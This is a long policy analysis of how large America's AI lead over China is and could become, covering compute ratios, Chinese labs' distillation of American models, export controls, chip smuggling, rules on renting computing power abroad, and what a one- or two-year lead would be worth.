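Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute might keep up, and asks whether each would help that lab more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has a tenfold advantage in effective compute.

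A lab with fewer chips could find better algorithms. Scarcity pushes engineers to economise, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. DeepSeek has invented several widely admired efficiency methods. But richer labs can run more experiments and pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Some discoveries also work better at larger scale, which favours labs with more chips. Epoch AI thinks richer labs are more likely to out-invent poorer ones than the reverse.

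The lab could instead copy the leader's methods, which can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Copying also goes both ways, especially when Chinese labs publish their models openly. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need for research compute.

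Epoch AI takes the option of using the leader's models most seriously, because it helps only the follower. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, the compute saving was several-fold on a set of hard science questions but more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the saving across many skills at once is several-fold but less than tenfold.

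A three- to fivefold saving is worth five to seven and a half months under the rule, so Epoch AI and IFP roughly agree, but their estimates are not independent because both rely on the R1 experiments. A twofold saving would be worth about three months and a tenfold saving about 11, which is a fair error range for IFP's estimate of 6.5 months.

### The dispute over distillation

Other estimates of the effect are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article puts the gap at three to six months, so by Khan's estimate, ending distillation could add somewhat less than another three to six months.

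ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole must be worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. The top labs pay high prices for the newest training data and for RL environments, the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error. Some months later, sellers offer the same material more widely and at far lower prices. A lab that waits can buy the same results for perhaps a tenth of the money and spend the rest elsewhere. ChinaTalk also adds two months to the gap to account for models that American labs have not yet released.

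Adding two months for unreleased models and more than 6.5 for drafting to the measured lead of seven months gives more than 15.5 months, but under IFP's rule the compute advantage should produce a lead of only 13. American labs may have other advantages, such as more experienced researchers, or one of the numbers may be too high.

Several people think the estimate for distillation is too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that data from a frontier model is a very good way to start a new model on reasoning, but strongly rejects the idea that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without it. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that several other things matter at least as much, including Chinese labs' own innovations, hacking and insiders. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asked policymakers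 to find out how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged", which helps explain why careful people disagree about them. A lab with no training set-up for a skill can improve a lot quickly, but most distillation is dull work such as cleaning up existing data. A single average of 6.5 months hides this difference.

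The gains seem to be largest in coding. ChinaTalk notes that MiniMax, which focused on software agents, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Alibaba later collected 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Coding is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones. This is evidence of a real effect, but it is not conclusive, because Chinese labs would focus on coding anyway if their customers wanted it.

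Toner's argument matters for policy even if IFP's total is right, because if theft, staff moves and published research supply half of what Chinese labs gain, stopping distillation recovers about three months rather than 6.5. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single out distillation among the American contributions to Chinese models because it is plausibly large and relatively easy to fix.

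ByteDance may provide the best evidence so far of how much distillation matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any models except the company's own, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. If ByteDance's models keep up with those of Moonshot and Alibaba through 2027, distillation probably matters less than IFP thinks. The comparison will be imperfect because ByteDance has far more money than the start-ups.

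### Harvesting less data

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made their models much harder to distill. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI had testers try to recover the reasoning its models now hide, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic may lose 5 to 7% of its revenue as a result, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic also expects people to find ways round the new measures.

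A 90% fall in data could reduce the benefit by much less. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to pass R1's abilities to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice the R1 exercise's total, and a 99% cut would leave 1 billion, a quarter of the R1 total. Today's coding agents probably need more data than the mathematical reasoning of early 2025, so the real threshold may be higher. But if the true cut is near 90%, the lower end of Anthropic's range, Chinese labs may have lost little.

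The defences are also weakest for software, where distillation seems to have helped most. Hiding a model's reasoning protects it well when the answer is a single number, but a customer who pays for software has to receive it and can test whether it works.

There are some early signs of an effect. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has fewer chips, and that DeepSeek is struggling with the hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware also projects a nine-month gap, which is about what the rule gives if the defences cancel a little over a third of the benefit of drafting. That is still three months short of a 12-month lead.

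Export controls should make defences against distillation more effective, because a small model can learn only so much from a large one. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 72.6%, and a distilled model about 25 times smaller scored 28.9%. IFP concludes that limiting China's chips also limits what it can gain from distillation. Anthropic makes a similar claim, and the R1 results support it.

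The ratios of 50 and 670 are therefore probably too high, because they assume that drafting closes 6.5 months of the gap however far ahead the Americans are in chips. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. But a leader who is further ahead has more to copy. If drafting always closed half the gap, as it does now in IFP's estimate, a 12-month lead would take 170 times the compute and a 24-month lead about 28,000 times. The evidence on model size makes it unlikely that drafting would keep closing half the gap, but no one has measured drafting at ratios much above 16.

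*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that Washington close the loopholes for chips, models and chipmaking tools together to extend the lead. Starting from a 16-fold compute advantage, tripling the ratio would add about five months, and ending drafting would add 6.5. Doing both would bring the lead to about 18 months, in the middle of Anthropic's range, which supports closing the loopholes together.

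### Does a lead in compute compound?

Under IFP's rule, a constant ratio gives a constant lead. In Anthropic's good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, so either the ratio must keep rising or the lead must help to extend itself. Automated AI research is the main way a lead could do that. A lab with more chips can run more copies of a better model, and those copies find better algorithms, which make the next model even better at research.

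Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in ability even if the ratio of compute never changed. It described the gains in April 2026 as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. If AI Futures Project's figure for a thousandfold increase in researchers scales down evenly, 16 times as many researchers would make progress about 3.6 times faster. The leader would also have 16 times as much compute for experiments, so its advantage might be larger.

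A RAND team has modeled the economics of this kind of feedback for a leader and a follower in the race to human-level AI. In the model, better technology leads to wider use, the developer learns from that use how to improve the technology, and the income pays for more hardware. A shortage of hardware can also slow the process by limiting how many customers a company can serve. American labs face that limit now. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon expects to be unable to meet its customers' demand for computing this year or next.

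Whether compounding has started is unclear. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Amodei has more recently reported much faster progress since the summer, but the measured gap with China hasn't widened much in that time. A simple METR forecast predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. If METR is closer, AI research will be only partly automated in 2028, and compounding will have had little time to have an effect. IFP adds that even full automation might only sustain the present rate of progress, because experiments still need compute and good ideas get harder to find.

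If automation does speed things up, the lead depends on how much of the speed-up reaches China. Suppose that American labs double their pace in January 2027, with Chinese models seven months behind. By the end of 2028 the gap would be:

| Chinese labs' pace, compared with their pace now | Gap at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| The same | 15.5 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 9.5 months |
| Twice as fast | 3.5 months |

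If Chinese labs get none of the benefit, the gap reaches Anthropic's range without any change in policy. If they get all of it, the gap halves to 3.5 months, but the difference in ability stays the same because progress is now twice as fast.

Some of the benefit will certainly reach China. Programmers in Chinese labs use American models as assistants, and distillation has been concentrated on coding, which makes up most of AI research. CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that distillation saves Chinese labs' own compute and lets them keep the gains at a time when AI-assisted research may speed up development. American labs could respond by keeping their strongest research models to themselves. But they would lose the customers who would have paid for those models, and there is no evidence that any lab except Anthropic has an internal model far enough ahead to make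 this worthwhile.

### Losing the lead

The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who speeds up and slows down with the boat but never passes it. As long as Chinese labs depend on American models, faster American progress gives them better models to learn from, so the gap tends to stay at roughly the time it takes to copy, which is some months. The gap doesn't grow just because American labs try harder.

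Stealing a model would end the American lead in quality at once, at least for that model. IFP says that American companies currently can't stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing model weights. It expects foreign governments to prioritize stealing any model that could fully automate AI research, because they could use it to train the next one. A Chinese lab with a sixteenth of the compute could run only about a sixteenth as many copies, so it could still do less with the stolen model.

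Better algorithms also limit how long any particular capability stays out of rivals' reach. If training efficiency rises tenfold a year and the methods spread, a lab with a hundredth of the leader's compute can train an equivalent model two years later without buying more chips. A lab with a sixteenth of the compute needs a little over 14 months. The leader will have better models by then, so the gap between the best models can persist even though rivals eventually match each capability. For a dangerous capability, such as finding software flaws, the important measure is how long rivals take to match it.

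China might also stop imitating US labs, because some leaders of its AI companies worry that copying will keep it behind. Zhang told ByteDance staff that distillation "will, at best, allow us to continually close the gap", according to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality. AI Under Heaven compares China's imitation to the Soviet Union's attempt to copy American microchips exactly, which kept it permanently in second place.

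If Zhang and Liang are right, cutting off distillation could have the effect Jensen Huang predicts for chip controls. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that labs distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast". Without that shortcut they would have to build it, and Epoch AI thinks they need much of it anyway, since models learn to reason across many kinds of task largely through trial and error. This would make Chinese labs slower in 2027 and 2028 but better able to work alone afterwards. How much better is a guess, and the compute shortage would still hold them back. But the benefit would come in the years just after the lead Anthropic wants, when China catches up with the models of 2028 in Anthropic's good scenario.

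## How much computing power will each side have by 2028?

The length of the American lead depends heavily on how much more compute the United States has than China. Published figures for the ratio range from 5 to 100. Most are reasonable but measure different things.

### Made, owned and used

Chinese companies make few advanced AI chips, but they own many more because they have also bought American ones, and they can use still more by renting. In these comparisons, American production means chips designed by American companies, although TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

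Compute can also be counted by location. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

| US-China ratio | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | Compute that each side produces | IFP |
| About 25 | Nvidia's output in 2026 and Huawei's | Epoch AI |
| About 16 | Compute that the top labs can use, including rented chips | IFP, as ChinaTalk describes it |
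| About 11 | Compute that each country could use if Washington restricted Chinese access further | A study cited by Anthropic |
| About 10 | Compute that each country can use now | IFP |
| About 7 | Compute located in each country | Epoch AI |
| About 5 | Each country's expected share of the world's advanced chips through 2027 | AI Futures Project |

The production ratios differ partly because Nvidia is only one American supplier. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. JPMorgan puts Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, compared with more than 80% from 2023 to 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Comparing Nvidia with Huawei will therefore understate the American advantage by more each year.

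80,000 Hours describes the figure of 16 as a ratio between the two countries, but ChinaTalk's description fits better with IFP's separate figure of 10 for the countries as a whole.

The ratio of 11 is the hardest figure to interpret. Anthropic cites it as the result of stricter rules, but IFP estimates that the United States already has a ratio of about that size and expects stricter rules to push it well over 100. IFP's higher figure includes tighter limits on chipmaking tools, which would reduce China's chip production as well as its access to chips, but that can hardly explain a tenfold difference. Under IFP's rule for converting ratios into months, a ratio of 11 gives a lead of about 11 months before any drafting, so it doesn't support Anthropic's own range of 12 to 24 months.

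Even the ratio between labs' total compute doesn't show how much each uses to develop new models. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs, which used the vast majority of theirs to meet daily demand, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Leading AI companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers, according to IFP. If American labs used 60% of their compute for development and Chinese labs used 20%, a 16-fold advantage in total compute would be a 48-fold advantage in development compute.

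### How much Huawei can make

The most detailed forecast of Chinese production is a report that Epoch AI updated in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, the report also measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that could do as much arithmetic. By that measure, Huawei's output is worth 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei's is just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the end of the error range most favourable to Huawei, it is 6%.

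Lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon, limits how good each Huawei chip can be. The Dutch company ASML can't sell China its most advanced machines, so SMIC has to make fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older machines. This is slow and expensive, and Epoch AI expects it to keep SMIC from making much denser chips before 2030. TSMC already fits about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area. Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips with each generation, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. The Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, should come close to the Nvidia B200 of late 2024.

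High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can make. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the American restrictions of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smugglers and on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would still make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

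The 1% comes from multiplying two gaps. In 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable HBM, and its chips will do about 9 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a combined ratio of about 100 to 1. The same calculation for 2026 gives nearly 200 to 1, because the memory gap that year is 73-fold. So China is gaining on Nvidia in chips it can make entirely by itself, even though Huawei's share of total output is set to fall as the stockpile runs out.

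These figures count only arithmetic capacity. Answering users' questions depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory, and by that measure Huawei would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Software puts Huawei further behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

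### Could Chinese production do better?

The 1% is closer to a floor than a central forecast because it leaves out chips that use other kinds of memory. About 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese HBM, and another 750,000 use slower memory that CXMT could also supply. Each chip is worth roughly half an H100, so together they equal about 500,000 H100s, four times as much as the HBM chips alone. If Huawei kept the same proportions in 2028, its output would be about 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI sees no sign of this in Huawei's published plans, and slower memory suits only some kinds of work. But Huawei designed chips with slower memory for 2026 because it was short of HBM, and it could do so again.

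Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, would add about a quarter to Huawei's total if Huawei's share of Chinese production stays near the 80% that Epoch AI assumes.

The analyst firm Futurum is more optimistic about China. Its *Escape Velocity* expects Chinese memory makers to reach HBM4, the current generation, by 2028, and Chinese AI chips to become independent of foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028. It reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew 13.9-fold between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, to $4.73 billion. That figure is hard to reconcile with Huawei's own forecast of about $12 billion from AI chips in all of 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported from the Financial Times. Four quarters at $4.73 billion would bring in almost $19 billion. Revenue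 is also a poor measure of computing power when customers can't buy the better foreign product.

The disagreement about memory is smaller than it looks. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei is counting on suppliers to get close to HBM4 by the end of 2028, but it doubts they can make enough of this memory.

Foreign help would matter more. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's, but Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Foreign chipmaking tools are a more realistic form of help. China's production has relied on American and allied machines, and IFP says the controls on immersion lithography, the older method that SMIC depends on, still don't cover the whole country. The MATCH Act, which supporters hope to pass as part of the annual defence bill, would close that gap.

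Chinese production could matter much more after 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about memory. That is 12 to 18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably be making more by 2030.

### Licensed sales

China has turned away most of the American chips it could legally buy. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions Washington attached to H200 sales in January, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers.

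Beijing was limiting imports too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

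Nvidia stopped these shipments in November, after selling $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had left the company a week earlier. The American licensing rule still stands, so sales could resume if Nvidia and Beijing both wanted them.

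Chinese companies have also found a legal substitute. 80,000 Hours reports that this year they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards, which fall just under the American limits.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. The range is wide because nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, but trade statistics give the estimate some support. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

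Enforcement can work. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries. IFP wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to report their location.

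### Renting abroad

Renting is the largest channel, and its law changed most in 2026. IFP estimated in October that overseas data centres would supply 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, with about three-quarters of that overseas compute in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Distance is a small obstacle to renting. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia servers and bring it home. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand.

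The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, but the Senate had still not passed it in November. The bill lapses if the Senate doesn't vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Two members of the House introduced a milder bill in June. It would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The administration restricted remote access without Congress, through a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 15 November and that took effect four days later. Anyone supplying covered chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US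 AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, so the limit rules out serious training at any one site, and sites that share work count as one. Chinese companies could still run models for customers from many small, separate data centres.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, unless they are owned by American companies.

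The rule could fail in several ways. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos, and the same chips can train AI models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions the legal basis. BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and it asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now says its October 2023 rule already banned the practice, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some amusement. The BIS (2026) announcement also notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and may change the rule. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures.

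The investment bank Jefferies thinks the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At Nvidia's latest quarterly rate, that is 10 to 14% of the total, several times Huawei's share of output. The estimate probably includes lost sales to non-Chinese customers. If it doesn't, Chinese companies were planning to rent far more than IFP estimated, and closing the channel would hurt them more than IFP's figures imply. Kress expects no effect on total revenue because other buyers are waiting for the chips, so most of the compute Chinese companies lose should go to their competitors.

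### What could hold the United States back?

The United States could have the chips but lack the electricity to run them. IFP cites a projection that data centres will use 9 to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% in 2024. New transmission lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025. This is little use to its AI labs while they lack chips, but it would let them quickly put to use any chips they obtained.

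Local opposition is growing as well. Communities and regulators blocked or delayed dozens of American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. New York has paused permits for the largest data centres, and Texas has halted new grid approvals until it finishes an audit. IFP wants Congress to speed up permits in places that volunteer to host data centres. American companies can also build abroad, and the November rule exempts them from the new licence requirements in the five countries.

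Funding is harder to judge. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 as investors worried about how companies would pay for new data centres. Nvidia's sales haven't suffered yet. Its revenue for the quarter ending in October was $115.8 billion, up 103% on the year before, and it expects about $130 billion in the next quarter (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). But those figures reflect commitments that customers made before or during the drop in share prices. The number of data centres that open in 2028 will depend on financing in 2027.

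A long slump in AI investment would hurt both countries. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Three ratios for 2028

A rough forecast can start from today's 16-to-1 ratio of compute between the top American and Chinese labs. Before the November rule, 80,000 Hours expected American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese compute by the end of 2027, and IFP expected renting to supply 31%. If China's usable compute is set at 1, these estimates imply about 0.33 from Chinese chips, 0.31 from rented American chips, and 0.36 from American chips that Chinese companies buy or smuggle.

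The ratio stays at 16 only if each part grows as fast as American compute. The table shows the parts adjusted for how the channels might develop. The adjustments are guesses, chosen to show how much each channel matters.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Rented chips | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| American chips bought or smuggled | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| China's total | 1.51 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
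| American compute | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| **Ratio** | **About 8** | **About 23** | **About 100** |

In the low case, Chinese chip production keeps up with American growth and then doubles again, which would require large amounts of foreign memory or much better Chinese memory. Courts or the administration undo the remote-access rule, Beijing lets in the H200s, and shortages of power or money cut planned US compute by a quarter. Each of these is possible, but it would be surprising if they all happened by 2028.

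The middle case assumes that the rule stops half of the renting and that Chinese chip production grows half as fast as American compute. Smuggling makes up for lost H200 sales, because companies that can't rent chips have more reason to smuggle them. This is the most likely of the three cases if the rule survives, and under IFP's conversion it adds less than two months to the American lead.

The high case would add almost nine months. It requires renting to stop completely, smuggling and other purchases to fall by 80%, as server imports from Malaysia and Singapore did, and Huawei to have little HBM made outside China. Several governments, including some that earn a good deal from data centres with Chinese customers, would also have to enforce the rules for two years.

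The split between sources covers all of China's compute, while the figure of 16 covers the top labs. If those labs rent more than other Chinese companies, as Moonshot's use of compute in Thailand suggests, the new rule will affect them more and the ratio in the middle case will be higher than 23. A blockade of Taiwan would change all three cases, because it would cut off most of the world's supply of new American chips while leaving China's factories running.

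## What is a lead of one or two years worth?

Anthropic assumes in its May paper that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies a durable advantage over China. A long lead could do this if the United States used new capabilities before China had them, or used them to change China's behavior. Since September, Anthropic's chief executive has stressed that a lead could also be used to slow down and make AI safer without falling behind.

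### Eight months with Mythos

The best recent example of early access is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose general abilities made it very good at finding and combining software flaws. Selected partners got it in April 2026. No Chinese lab had shown a model as good by early December, though 80,000 Hours expects one within months.

The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* suggested that a Chinese model released in June might already match Mythos at cybersecurity. If it meant Z.ai's GLM-5.2, official tests contradict this. They found that model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than Mythos.

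The clearest gain from those eight months was in defence. Firefox's developers fixed hundreds of flaws and most users received the repairs automatically, so a few months' head start was enough for a browser. But a power company may run the same control equipment for 20 years and rarely update it, so a flaw that Mythos finds there could still be open when a Chinese model finds it too. The value of a lead to defenders depends on how many repairs people can finish before the rival catches up. Extending the lead from 6 months to 18 would help slow organisations much more than fast ones.

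An attacker could also use the head start to break into networks before the other side finds the holes. Nobody outside government knows whether American agencies used Mythos this way. JPMorganChase, which has tested the model, warns in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) that such a capability could widen the gap between countries "overnight". The bank also expects China to build something comparable, and American banks and power grids will then face the same threat.

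Beijing's behavior changed little while it lacked such a model, according to the public record. Its officials kept limiting imports of Nvidia chips, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule on rented computing power. In September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which fits Anthropic's view that a lead makes China more willing to talk. But the United States also had an interest in a hotline, and nobody has shown that Mythos led to it.

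Washington had more obvious power over its friends. On 12 June it cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an unpublished letter, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, this would damage American AI companies as well as their customers. Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised that anyone would be able to download it. A country can use a lead in models to pressure its customers, but each time it does, it gives them a reason to choose a model that nobody can cut off.

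### Having a technology and using it

Jeffrey Ding's case against Anthropic's paper rests on a broader theory from his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding thinks a country's rise depends on how widely it uses the technologies that affect every industry, while the usual account is that a country rises by dominating a new industry and taking the profits before others copy it. Before 1914, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power by spreading machine tools and standard parts through its factories and training many more mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American companies adopted computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States.

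A one-year lead is decisive when organisations can put a technology to use within months, but when they need a decade, a modest difference in the speed of adoption cancels it. Suppose American organisations need ten years to make full use of some generation of AI, and Chinese organisations start a year later but need only eight. China finishes a year before the United States. If the same work takes ten months in the United States and eight in China, and China still starts a year later, it finishes ten months after the United States.

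So far AI adoption looks slow. JPMorganChase estimates that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, but finds no productivity gain in the economy as a whole. The armed forces may be adopting AI even more slowly. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security officials for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, and the officials often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the armed forces to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw "wired shut".

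It isn't clear which country would adopt AI faster. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* ("The AI race is getting out of control"), a summary of a *Foreign Policy* article. The article adds that nobody knows exactly what the percentages measure. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) puts China ahead in physical AI, such as robots, and the United States ahead in software. Ding's findings on cloud computing and military technology suggest that China is the slower adopter. If so, slow diffusion makes the American lead less urgent, but it doesn't mean China wins.

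Ding's history is weakest as a guide to capabilities that a small team can use. Pruet and colleagues describe one such capability in military planning. Some moves look good for several steps and then turn out to be traps. A side that can reliably plan 11 steps ahead can set traps that a side planning 10 steps ahead can't see, so a small difference between the two sides' models could produce a sudden difference in results. Only the planning staff would have to change how it worked. But the rest of the army would still have to carry out the plan, and an enemy could respond by avoiding complicated operations.

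Faster science is another possible exception. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030. If the United States got that speed-up a year before China did, it would gain a lead of nine years' worth of progress at today's rate. As long as both sides then worked at the same speed, the United States would keep that advantage in knowledge, and China would stay about 11 months behind. The advantage could be enough to threaten submarines that navies expect to stay hidden for decades. But the United States would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea, which could easily take longer than the 11 months. Pruet and colleagues add that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, and no sound way to project them.

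Much of the American advantage may come from running more AI models rather than better ones. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one. Even if Chinese models caught up in quality, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its companies and armed forces.

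### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had the bomb. Pruet and colleagues suggest that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to the arrival of powerful AI.

American officials disagreed widely about how long the US atomic monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought it could last as long as 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the project's science, wrote in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency called mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. It repeated that estimate in a report dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

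Groves was so confident partly because he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had been buying up the known supplies, much as Washington now tries to keep advanced chips from China. But mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia supplied the Soviets with enough. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, also passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. By that estimate, spying shortened the American lead from six or seven years to about four.

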